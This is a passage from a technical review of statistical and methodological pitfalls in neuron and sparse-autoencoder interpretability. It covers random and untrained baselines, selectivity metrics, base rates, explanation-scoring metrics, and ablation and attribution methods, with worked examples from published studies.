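(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1.

This gave t = 0.158 and selected 129 features. By the formula, at most 11 can have had scores of −0.158 or below.

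The guarantee depends on knowing the joint distribution of the features, which Enkhbayar approximated as multivariate normal. Sparse autoencoder features are never negative and are often exactly zero, so the distributions of their knockoffs have visibly different shapes, and the actual false discovery rate could be above 10%. Enkhbayar chose the 512 features by mean activation, without using the labels, so the selection doesn't bias the test, but it favours frequently active features and can exclude rare, specific ones.

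Some of the paper's conclusions go further than the method allows. Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the features carry no relevant signal. But the test measures whether a feature adds information beyond all the others, so two near-copies of a good sentiment feature could both fail. Enkhbayar also treats features with strongly negative scores as misleading, although useless features are expected to have negative scores under this method.

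The paper cites a difference of 1.79 standard deviations between the scores of selected and rejected features as evidence of a clear separation. This is another selection effect, since splitting pure normal noise into the top quarter and the rest would give a difference of about 2.5 standard deviations. The reported 77.4% accuracy is for sentences the classifier was trained on, so held-out sentences would be a better test.

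### Random directions and untrained networks

A neuron can pass every test so far and still not be unusual, because those tests only address sampling error. A random direction, meaning a random mixture of the layer's neurons, may also have a real association with a concept, because the layer's activations contain information about it. That association would hold up with more data and on held-out texts. To find out whether a neuron stands out, researchers need to run the same search on random directions or on a network that has learned nothing. Bolukbasi and colleagues did much the same with random directions in BERT.

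Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with some weights fixed at random values. Those for Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 features each. In one test, they classified texts using the single feature that best separated texts with a concept from texts without it. With random output weights, accuracy was 0.70, the same as for a fully trained autoencoder. With random input weights, which largely determine when a feature is active, it was 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. They explain that among tens of thousands of features, some will inevitably correlate with a concept by chance.

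Their headline comparison, an interpretability score of 0.87 for the random baseline against 0.90 for trained autoencoders, is less striking than it sounds because the baseline's output weights could change during training. They only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. That leaves considerable room for learning, since a vector at that limit can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a direction orthogonal to its starting point. With random input weights, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability. The experiment is strong evidence against trusting the best of many features, but weaker evidence that random features are as interpretable as trained ones.

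In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to judge which highlighted tokens had activated a feature. In many cases, the scores for these judgements were similar for trained and random models, especially the larger ones. When each token received fresh random noise every time it appeared, scores fell almost to chance.

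This seems to happen because a random network still passes on information about which word it received. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. In random models, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, while in trained models they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A feature that responds only to "school" is easy to describe, but it doesn't show that the model has learned anything about schools.

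P-values can also come from comparing a trained network with untrained ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained simple classifiers on BERT's activations and on those of 100 randomly reinitialised copies, then used the permutation formula with random networks in place of shuffled labels. Classifiers on every layer of the trained model predicted film-review sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than those on the random copies. For parts of speech, only classifiers on the middle layers did significantly better. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already present in the tokens and survives random layers.

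The right control therefore depends on the claim. Shuffled labels test whether an association exists, random directions test whether the neuron does better than an arbitrary mixture of neurons, and an untrained network tests whether training produced the association. A particular neuron has no counterpart in a network with new random weights, so the fair comparison is between the best results from searching each network in full. If the best of 98,304 trained neurons has a standardised mean difference of 1.2, and the best neurons in untrained copies usually reach 1.1, training has added little to what the search would have found without it.

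## Do high scores show that a neuron detects a concept?

A neuron can have a real association with a concept and still be a poor detector of it. "This neuron detects dogs" could mean that the images that activate the neuron contain dogs, or that images with dogs activate it. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 images contain dogs. A neuron that is active on ten images, all with dogs, fits the first meaning but misses 90% of the images with dogs. A neuron that is active on 5,000 images, including all 100 with dogs, fits the second meaning, but only 2% of the images that activate it contain dogs.

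The first meaning concerns P(concept given active) and the second P(active given concept). Bayes' rule connects them:

P(concept given active) = P(active given concept) × P(concept) / P(active).

For the second neuron, this is 1 × 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. Some of the usual statistics estimate different parts of the equation, and others estimate none of it.

| Statistic | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Share of top-activating examples with the concept | P(concept given a very high activation) |
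| Share of all active inputs with the concept | P(concept given active) |
| Fraction active on inputs with the concept | P(active given concept) |
| Fraction active on the whole dataset | P(active) |
| Mann–Whitney U divided by the number of pairs | Chance that an input with the concept has a higher activation than one without |
| Maximum, mean or z-score | No probability involving the concept |

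When Voita and colleagues searched OPT for token detectors, they required both conditional probabilities to be at least 95%. Researchers who read only top-activating examples are checking a version of the first probability, how often the concept is present when the neuron fires, and only for the neuron's highest activations.

### The class-mean selectivity index

Selectivity is how far a neuron's activity separates inputs with a concept from inputs without it. One common measure compares two means:

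selectivity index = (μ_A − μ_notA) / (μ_A + μ_notA),

where μ_A is the neuron's mean activation on class A and μ_notA is its mean on everything else. If activations are never negative, the index ranges from −1 to 1, and it is 1 when only members of the class activate the neuron.

If a neuron outputs a fixed value s on a share h of the class and a share r of other inputs, and zero otherwise, its means are sh and sr, and the index is (h − r)/(h + r). The index depends only on the ratio of h to r, so it doesn't show how strongly the neuron activates or what share of the class activates it.

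| Active on the class | Active on other inputs | Selectivity index |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 0.82 |
| 2% | 0.01% | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 0% | 1 |

The second neuron misses 98% of the class but scores higher than the first, which misses 10%. The third has a perfect score but responds to one in a thousand members of the class.

The index can also be far too low. If neuron C output 12 on every member of a class and 10 on everything else, it would separate them perfectly, but its index would be only 2/22, or 0.09. With gated neurons, the index can fall outside its normal range. For example, a mean of 1 on the class and −0.5 elsewhere gives 1.5/0.5 = 3.

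Some selectivity doesn't require training. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* found units selective for 39 of 1,000 object classes in image networks with random weights.

### A butterfly unit in AlexNet

A 2020 study in *Vision Research* compared several measures of selectivity on units of AlexNet, an image classifier trained on photographs from 1,000 classes. For one unit in a late hidden layer, fc6.1199, 59 of the 60 images that activated it most were monarch butterflies. Its selectivity index for monarch butterflies was about 0.92, so its mean activation on them was about 24 times its mean on other images (1.92/0.08).

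The unit did much worse on other measures. Only 59 of the 1,241 monarch butterflies in the data were among the top 60 images, and the unit's activation was zero on 72 of the 1,241. At the best threshold for telling these butterflies from other images, over 99% of the images above the threshold were something else. The researchers also examined units in other networks that earlier work had called object detectors. These had low hit rates, P(active given concept), and high false-alarm rates, the share of other inputs that activate the unit. The researchers concluded that image classifiers of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

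The first of these numbers is weak evidence. A list of 60 images can't contain more than 60 of the 1,241 butterflies, so even a perfect detector would have only 4.8% of them in its top 60. The butterfly unit had 4.75%. The number does show that the top 60 images give no information about the other 1,182 butterflies.

The 72 butterflies with zero activation are better evidence, because the unit misses them at any threshold above zero. But they are only 5.8% of the total, and the unit responded at least slightly to the rest.

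### What base rates do to the 99%

The figure of over 99%, which sounds the most damaging, depends heavily on how rare butterflies are. Suppose a detector has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 9%. With 1,000 classes, a single class might be 0.2% of the images. A set of 100,000 images would then include 200 butterflies, of which 180 would exceed the threshold, along with 8,982 of the 99,800 other images. About 98% of the images above the threshold would not show butterflies. If butterflies were 0.1% of the images, that share would be 99%.

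The same detector would look good on a set with equal numbers of butterflies and other images, because 91% of the images above the threshold would be butterflies. At a base rate of 0.1%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 9% to 0.09% for even half of the images above the threshold to be butterflies. So a unit can separate butterflies from other images fairly well even when 99% of the images above its threshold are not butterflies.

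The best threshold also depends on the criterion used to choose it. One common criterion is to maximise the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. This ignores how rare the class is, so it tends to set the threshold low. A higher threshold gives a purer set of images, as with the top 60, but misses more butterflies.

Much of the criticism still holds. Neither the 98% nor the 0.92 measures how the unit behaves on most butterflies, and if all we know is that the unit is above its best threshold, the input is probably not a butterfly. The name "butterfly detector" is therefore misleading if it suggests that the unit can identify butterflies by itself.

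However, the network can combine evidence from several units. An activation ten times as likely on butterflies as on other images raises the odds of a butterfly tenfold, from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Three such activations would raise the odds to about even if the units were independent given the class. Real units are correlated, so it would take more of them, but a unit can still provide useful evidence for a class without being a detector of it. Ablation, covered in the next section, can test whether the network uses that evidence.

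### Sparse autoencoder features that miss their own concept

Sparse autoencoder features might do better on P(active given concept), because training pushes them towards a single meaning. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They avoided writing descriptions of the features, since a bad description could make a good feature look unreliable. They gave a language model 15 short texts that activated a feature and asked for ten new texts like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

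Of 10,000 features sampled from an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B, 2,061 could be tested. Most had high sensitivity. But among 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Someone reading the top examples could not tell these features from the others.

The new texts seem to be good enough imitations, at least to a human reader. Human judges who did not know which texts were which rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

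The 82 features are only 6% of the interpretable ones, and some may be included by chance. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.7, tested on ten texts, would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time. But Tian and colleagues also excluded features that activated too rarely to supply 15 examples and features that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. These exclusions removed about four fifths of the sample, and the remaining features are probably simpler than average.

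They also found that average sensitivity falls as autoencoders get wider. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on inputs that a more specific feature covers. For example, a "mathematics" feature may not activate on algebra because the autoencoder has a separate algebra feature, and activating one feature instead of two keeps activations sparse.

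### Eighteen ways to score an explanation

Both conditional probabilities matter, so an explanation's score should fall if either is low. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked whether 18 metrics do this. They describe every metric as comparing the neuron's activations on a set of inputs with labels showing which of those inputs contain the concept. The labels can come from people, a dataset or another model.

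In one example, a dataset has six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pet neuron" is active on the first three, and its correct explanation is "pet".

Let B be the number of inputs that activate the neuron and contain the concept. The paper defines recall as B divided by the number of inputs that activate the neuron, and precision as B divided by the number that contain the concept. IoU (intersection over union) is B divided by the number of inputs that activate the neuron, contain the concept, or both. F1 is 2B divided by the sum of the recall and precision denominators.

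| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| Cat | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Pet | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 6/6 = 1 |
| Animal | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 6/9 = 0.67 |

Recall gives "animal" a perfect score although it is too general, and precision gives "dog" and "cat" perfect scores although they are too specific. Only IoU and F1 score "pet" above the other concepts.

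These definitions are easy to misread because they treat the neuron's activity as the truth and the explanation as a prediction of it. Recall is therefore P(concept given active), and precision is P(active given concept). Many researchers treat the concept as the truth and the neuron as the predictor, which swaps the two names. The butterfly unit's 98% is P(concept given active), so it is recall under these definitions but precision under the other convention.

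### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the pet example into two tests that work for any metric. Both start from the correct concept for a neuron, or the best one available. The missing-labels test removes half of the concept's labels at random, which imitates an explanation that is too specific. The extra-labels test doubles the number of labeled inputs by adding the label to others at random, which imitates an explanation that is too general. The score should fall in both cases. A metric passes if the score drops by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons, in real networks and in simulations.

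The clearest example of why many metrics fail is a neuron that is active on exactly the inputs with its concept, which make up 0.1% of all inputs. Every metric in the table starts at 1 for the correct labels.

| Metric | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.9995 | 0.5 |
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 |
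| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| AUPRC | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

Recall fails the extra-labels test because it looks only at active inputs, and the extra labels all go to inactive ones.

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is here the chance that an active input has a higher concept label than an inactive one, with ties counted as half. The extra labels go to about 0.1% of the inactive inputs. Each of these now has the same label as the active inputs instead of a lower one, so AUC falls by half of 0.1%, or 0.0005. The drop is small because the errors are a tiny share of the inactive inputs, even though the explanation is now wrong half of the time it predicts activity.

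The mean activation difference is the neuron's mean activation on inputs with the concept minus its mean on the rest. It fails the other test for a similar reason. When half the labels are missing, the inputs that are still labeled have a mean of 1. The other half are counted as inputs without the concept, which raises that group's mean from 0 to only 0.0005. The class-mean selectivity index uses the same two means, so it has the same weakness and would fall only from 1 to 0.999.

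IoU and F1 ignore inputs where the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent, so a large number of these inputs can't raise the score. Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of activations and concept labels, divided by the Euclidean norms of both lists, so inputs where both are zero also add nothing to it. Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity after subtracting each list's mean, which makes little difference for an on/off neuron that is rarely active. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, so it falls when either is poor.

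On real neurons from vision and language models, the five passing metrics dropped as they should for between 93.6% and 99.9% of neurons. In the extra-labels test, recall never dropped and AUC dropped for only 59% of neurons. In the missing-labels test, mean activation difference dropped for 60%. The five metrics still passed when the tests used real subclasses and superclasses for an image classifier instead of random labels.

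### How the sample can inflate a score

A metric's behaviour also depends on the inputs it is computed on. Correlation passes both tests on a random sample, but it fails the extra-labels test when half of the sample comes from the neuron's top activations, as in several well-known scoring methods. If a concept is present in 0.1% of inputs, 25 random inputs will almost never include one of the extra labels, so an explanation that covers twice as many inputs as it should will usually score as well as a correct one.

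The same applies to the AUC scores that *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* calculates with random inactive examples. The paper also uses harder inactive examples, which are more likely to show that a description is too broad.

SAEBench, a benchmark suite for sparse autoencoders, uses a simpler score. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), a language model reads a feature's description and predicts which text sequences activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions, or accuracy, which failed both tests. For a feature active in 0.1% of sequences, always predicting "inactive" is 99.9% accurate on a random sample and 50% accurate on a balanced one. A score of 0.9 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the sampled sequences activate the feature.

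The way a pipeline cuts out its examples can also affect scores. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined Neuronpedia's stored scoring runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small, in which a language model judges whether the marked tokens in a text fit an explanation. In 91.3% of the activating examples, the peak activation was on the centre token. A rule that ignored the explanation and answered "yes" whenever the centre token was marked reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positive and negative examples) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

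This means that a high score on such data need not come from a good explanation. It doesn't show that the language models used the shortcut, and their lower score suggests that they didn't use it fully. On ordinary text cut at random points, the best comparable rule scored only 0.015. On the same text, one scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations, which fell to 0.013 when Chen shuffled the explanations among features. Chen recommends reporting every score alongside that of the best rule that doesn't use an explanation.

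### When people supply the labels

Human labels are also unreliable when a concept is rare. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues measured an error rate of about 13% among paid raters, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". If a concept is present in 0.1% of images and raters err 13% of the time, over 99% of their positive labels will be wrong. A neuron that matched the concept perfectly would then have a correlation of only 0.07 with one rater's labels, and 0.14 with the majority vote of three.

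They correct for the errors by applying Bayes' rule to the votes, starting from a 1% chance that the concept is present. Three positive votes out of three raise this to 75%, but two out of three raise it to only 6%. A majority vote would count both as a definite yes.

The other obstacle is cost, since having three raters label a whole dataset for one explanation of one neuron would cost about $600. The researchers therefore chose mainly images where the neuron's activation and a cheap model's guess about the concept were both far from average, and gave each image less weight the more likely it was to be chosen. This weighting, which top-and-random scoring lacks, removes the bias from oversampling, so the result still estimates the correlation over the whole dataset. The method needs about one-thirtieth as many labels as random sampling.

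### Limits of the metrics that pass

In the 18-metric comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues present their tests as necessary but not sufficient, so a metric such as cosine similarity can pass and still be bad. When they added 1 to every activation of a set of neurons with known concepts, cosine similarity's score for ranking correct explanations above incorrect ones fell from 0.90 to 0.04. Correlation's score didn't change. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend correlation instead because a constant shift has no functional importance, since the next layer's biases can absorb it.

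Correlation also had the highest average score, 0.88 out of 1, when the metrics were used to rank explanations for neurons with known concepts. F1 and IoU scored 0.81, and precision scored 0.80 even though it fails the missing-labels test. Mean activation difference scored 0.70 and recall 0.67. Most of these neurons were in the final layer, where each one stands for a class by design, and the paper cautions that hidden neurons may be different.

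A perfect detector can have a correlation well below 1. If a neuron is active on exactly the inputs that contain a rare concept, but its activation strengths follow an exponential distribution, its correlation with the concept labels is about 0.71, the same as for an on/off neuron whose explanation covers only half of its activity. A correlation of 0.7 can therefore come from a wrong explanation, or from a correct explanation of a neuron whose activation strength varies.

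The passing metrics also change with the base rate. The hypothetical detector with 90% hits and 9% false alarms has a correlation of 0.81 and an F1 of 0.90 when half of the inputs contain the concept. When 0.1% do, its correlation is 0.09 and its F1 is 0.02, though its hit and false-alarm rates are the same. Those two rates are therefore better for describing the neuron itself, while F1 and correlation describe how well it matches the concept in a particular dataset. Reporting the two rates with the base rate lets readers calculate the other metrics for an on/off detector.

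Finally, all 18 metrics compare a neuron's activations with its inputs, so a neuron could match "monarch butterfly" perfectly on every metric and have no effect on the model's output. Oikarinen and colleagues consider it equally important to explain that effect, and say that leaving it out is perhaps the most significant limitation of their framework.

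## Does an unusual neuron affect what the model does?

A feed-forward neuron affects the model's output only through what it adds to the hidden state. Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, write a feed-forward layer's output on one token as a sum over its neurons:

F = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ,

where aₖ is the activation of neuron k and vₖ is its output weight vector. A neuron's effect therefore depends on the size of aₖvₖ, on its direction, and on how later layers use that direction.

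The size is |a| × ‖v‖, the output-weighted activation. It survives the rescaling that makes raw activations arbitrary. But a neuron can add a large vector without changing the output of interest. Suppose that output is the difference between the model's scores for "are" and "is" as the next word. Let g be the gradient of this difference with respect to the hidden state, which shows how fast the difference changes as the hidden state moves in each direction. For small changes, the neuron's contribution is about

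g · (av) = a × ‖v‖ × ‖g‖ × cos(g, v).

The cosine is 1 if g and v point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. With ‖g‖ = 1, three hypothetical neurons might look like this:

| Neuron | Activation | Length of v | Output-weighted activation | Cosine with g | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 50 | 0.1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| U | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

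Ranking the neurons by activation or by output-weighted activation puts them in the opposite order from ranking them by effect. Neuron R may still matter for other outputs, since g depends on the prompt and the output.

Later layers also normalise the hidden state before using it, usually by dividing it by a measure of its size. The same added vector therefore contributes about half as much when the hidden state is twice as long. Adding a vector parallel to the hidden state changes only its length, and normalisation removes most of that change.

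### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

Ablation measures the effect directly by replacing a neuron's activation and running the rest of the model. The replacement value determines what the experiment compares:

- **Zero ablation** compares the model with one in which the neuron adds nothing.
- **Mean ablation** keeps the neuron's average contribution and removes only its variation.
- **Resampled ablation** substitutes the neuron's activation from a random other input, so the value is realistic but unrelated to the current input.

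The average squared change in the activation is μ² + σ² for zero ablation, σ² for mean ablation and 2σ² for resampling, where the original and replacement values vary independently. For neuron C, which always outputs 10 or 12, these averages are 122, 1 and 2. Zeroing C could badly damage the model just by removing a constant that later layers rely on. For neuron B, which outputs 2 on 10% of tokens, the averages are 0.4, 0.36 and 0.72, so the choice of method matters much less.

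A smaller change doesn't always do less damage. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed growing numbers of units from image networks and found that mean ablation was significantly more damaging than zero ablation, possibly because the mean can be a value the unit never produces. For example, mean ablation would set neuron B to 0.2 on every token, although B only outputs 0 or 2. The experiments on language neurons showed that zero can be just as unnatural for other neurons.

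Ablating one neuron at a time can also miss neurons that matter together. Suppose an output equals a₁ + a₂, capped at 1, and both activations are 1. Setting either activation to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0. So a neuron may carry information the model uses even if ablating it alone has no effect.

### Do selective units matter more?

Morcos and colleagues used ablation to test whether class-selective units are especially important. They studied a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network for ImageNet photographs. In the two photograph networks, a unit was a feature map, meaning one filter's outputs at every position in the image. For each unit, they calculated the class-mean selectivity index for its most activating class, then set the unit to zero and measured the change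 in test loss.

A unit's selectivity did not reliably predict its importance. The rank correlation between selectivity and the damage caused by ablation was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others.

The negative correlation may partly reflect depth. Later layers had more selective units, and removing units from early layers did more damage, so pooling all layers would produce a negative correlation even if no single layer had one. When Morcos and colleagues analysed each layer separately, most of the negative relationship came from early layers, and later layers showed none. The index can also be high for units that are almost never active, but the results were similar with mutual information, which is low for such units.

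Overall accuracy can also hide damage to individual classes. If removing a unit lowers accuracy on one of 1,000 equally common classes by 30 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.03 points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that some units are important for specific classes. The effects of removing units were more concentrated on particular classes than the effects of removing random directions, which were obtained by rotating the space of unit activations. For overall accuracy, units had only a small advantage over random directions.

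*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) argues that ablating a unit can show whether a trained network relies on it, but not whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos therefore penalised selectivity during training, an experiment summarised in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020). They found that networks didn't need to learn class selectivity, and that learning it sometimes made them worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that selectivity does seem important in the first epochs (passes through the training data). A unit's selectivity after training is therefore weak evidence about the unit's importance at that point, but the selectivity may be left over from a stage when it mattered more.

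### Removing "literary" neurons from GPT-2

*Atomic Literary Styling* reports that removing neurons associated with literary prose seemed to make a language model's writing more literary. Its author, Enkhbayar, compared Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* with a GPT-4 imitation of similar length, about 14,000 words. He ran both through GPT2-medium in segments of 512 tokens and averaged each neuron's activation over each segment, which gave 156 values per neuron for Melville and 153 for the imitation.

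He then ranked neurons by the size of their standardised mean difference, |d|, and tested the differences with Welch's test. The paper gives the model's total of 98,304 neurons, but its main results cover only the 32,768 in the last eight layers. The methods section describes a Bonferroni threshold of about 10⁻⁸, but the headline count of 27,122 significant neurons uses an uncorrected threshold of p < 0.05. About 1,600 of the 32,768 neurons would pass that threshold by chance if the test's assumptions held.

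The test's assumptions probably didn't hold, because the segments overlap and each set comes from a single text. The number of segments is also hard to explain. With the stated overlap of 128 tokens, 156 segments would require about 60,000 tokens, or more than four tokens per word. The number fits better if each segment started 128 tokens after the previous one, but then neighbouring segments would share three quarters of their text. The 309 segments therefore provide much less independent evidence than 309 separate samples would. Even a valid test would show only that the neurons distinguish these two texts, which differ in more than literary quality.

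The reported effect sizes also conflict. The largest |d| is 1.4 in the text and 3.12 in a table, and the average is about 0.1 in one place and 0.45 in another. With these sample sizes, p < 0.05 requires a |d| of about 0.22. If 83% of neurons passed, the average |d| would have to be at least 0.18, which rules out 0.1.

To test the neurons' effect, Enkhbayar set them to zero while the model generated text, and scored the text on short words, sentence length and commas. Removing the top ten neurons one at a time lowered the score in four cases, by up to 32.6%, but raised it by 8.8% on average. He then removed growing numbers of neurons from layer 21:

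| Neurons removed from layer 21 | Change in style score |
|---|---|
| 1 | −13.4% |
| 2 | about 0 |
| 5 | −8.0% |
| 10 | +10.8% |
| 20 | +14.0% |
| 50 | +25.7% |

Removing 50 neurons raised the score from 0.793 to 0.997. But in a separate test, removing neurons from one, two, three or four layers lowered the score every time, by 1.8% to 20.7%.

Enkhbayar suggests that the neurons may interfere with literary writing, perhaps by constraining style. The experiment is too weak to show this. The paper describes generating 250 tokens from each of three prompts, with random sampling, so scores could vary considerably by chance. It reports no ablation of random neurons to test whether removing any 50 has a similar effect. The paper also acknowledges that its score is crude. A long run of short words and commas could score well without being good prose.

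Other results in the paper make the explanation less convincing. When Enkhbayar amplified neurons that were more active on Melville, the text also had more short words, longer sentences and more commas. Amplifying and removing neurons therefore changed the style in the same direction, although the two experiments used different selections of neurons. The neuron whose removal did the most damage, number 3395 in layer 18, is missing from the paper's list of the 20 most discriminating neurons, even though the test was supposed to use the top ten. The study is a good reason to test neurons by intervention, but it is poor evidence about what these neurons do.

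### When a large ablation effect is misleading

Choosing units by their ablation effect can also mislead. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders on ten language models, repeating the training with different random seeds. They zeroed one feature at a time in the autoencoder's reconstruction, fed the result back into the model, and ranked features by the increase in loss. They counted a feature as recurring if its output direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a feature from another run.

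The features that looked most important were less likely to recur than features chosen at random. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features failed to recur, compared with about 27 of 50 random ones. Results were similar in Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models.

The cause is the very large activations described earlier, which put between 70% and 99.9% of the hidden state's variance along a single direction. An autoencoder can represent this direction with one feature, or with several whose sideways parts cancel. Suppose it must reconstruct a vector of length s along direction e, and let u be perpendicular to e. Two features with output directions

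d₁ = cos θ e + sin θ u and d₂ = cos θ e − sin θ u

reconstruct it exactly if each has an activation of s/(2 cos θ). If θ is 60°, both activations equal s. Removing one feature leaves half the required amount along e, but also a sideways error of 0.87s that the other feature had been cancelling. When s is very large, this can do serious damage, even though neither feature represents anything specific. Another training run can choose a different u and learn different features.

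Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by removing only the part of each top feature's contribution that was perpendicular to the dominant direction. In four models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage from removing the whole feature. Many solutions are possible because TopK autoencoders limit the number of active features but not their total activation. In GPT-2, adding a penalty on total activation raised the share of recurring top features from 6.4% to 94.9%.

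A simpler remedy is to exclude from the ranking any features that partly align with the dominant direction. This removed at most 4% of active features. In GPT-2, the average ablation effect of the top 50 fell from 0.097 to 0.013, but 77.5% of them now recurred. The new lists were also better for controlling behaviour. Delisle and Tan chose five features from each list and tried to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are" when the subject changed, without switching it when another noun changed. Success rose from 0% to 9.0% in GPT-2, 31.9% in Pythia-1.4B and 4.2% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

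The problem depends on the model, the layer and the type of ablation. In the two Gemma models, where the dominant direction was weaker, 87% and 92% of the top features recurred without any correction. When Delisle and Tan replaced every activation of a GPT-2 feature, including zeros, with a random one, only 4% of the top features recurred. When they left zeros alone and replaced positive activations with other positive ones, 83% did. The second method tests whether the feature's strength matters when it is active, so it gives little weight to the effects of switching the feature off.

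Ordinary neurons are part of the model, so they don't vary with an autoencoder's training seed. But the few neurons that produce the extreme values on first tokens could also have large ablation effects, because later layers rely on those values. Such an effect would be weak evidence about the concepts in a text.

### Choosing neurons by attribution

Ablating every neuron separately takes a lot of compute, because each neuron needs its own run on every prompt. Kavuri and colleagues need only one run per neuron, however many examples they use. They average the model's representations of many examples of a concept into one vector and feed it into the model. They then zero one neuron at a time and add up the absolute changes in the log-probabilities of words related to the concept. But the averaged vector is not a real input, and the calculation sends each layer's changed output straight to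 the final prediction step, so it ignores what later layers would do with the change.

Attribution scores all neurons at once by multiplying each neuron's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. For a feed-forward neuron, this gradient is g · v, so the attribution is a × (g · v), the estimated effect in the table of neurons R, T and U. Rescaling doesn't change the attribution, and unlike activation size, the attribution depends on how later layers use the neuron's output.

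In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues used attribution to find small sets of neurons responsible for subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. For pairs of prompts such as "The parents" and "The parent", they measured the difference between the scores of the plural and singular verbs. They scored each neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between the two prompts by a gradient. They selected the highest-scoring neurons on 300 pairs, then tested them on 40 other pairs while setting all other neurons to their mean activations.

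Their main measure, faithfulness, is

The share of the full model's difference that the selected neurons preserve, measured relative to ablating all neurons, is (difference with only the selected neurons intact − difference with all neurons ablated) / (difference in the full model − difference with all neurons ablated).

If the difference between the verb scores is 4 in the full model, 0 with all neurons ablated, and 3.6 with only the selected neurons intact, faithfulness is 0.9. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating only those neurons removed nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. A neuron selected at two token positions counts twice in this total.

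Arora and colleagues first tried integrated gradients, which average the gradient at several points between a baseline activation and the actual one. They needed fewer neurons with RelP, which treats some nonlinear steps as multiplication by a fixed number. For example, Swish(s) is s times 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and RelP holds the second factor at its value on the current input. RelP also needs only one backward pass through the model, compared with ten for their version of integrated gradients.

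Selecting neurons by activation size could have hidden this result. Arora and colleagues note that an earlier circuit-tracing study compared its learned features only with neurons whose activations passed a threshold. Such a threshold would keep neuron R and discard neuron U. A poor result for neurons chosen this way doesn't show that neurons are a bad basis for explaining a model.

Attribution still depends on a baseline. When Arora and colleagues traced prompts without a matched pair, they used zero as the baseline and manually excluded 12 neurons that were always active and appeared in the circuits for every dataset. Neuron C shows how a zero baseline can give such neurons large attributions. If the gradient is 0.5, C's attribution is 5 or 6 relative to zero, but −0.5 or 0.5 relative to its mean.

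Attribution also doesn't solve the problem of the dominant direction in sparse autoencoders. When Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2 features by activation times gradient, only 12.5% of the top 50 recurred in another run. In Gemma-2-9B, 16% recurred, compared with 92% for zero ablation. An attribution is an estimate based on small changes, so it needs checking by intervention.

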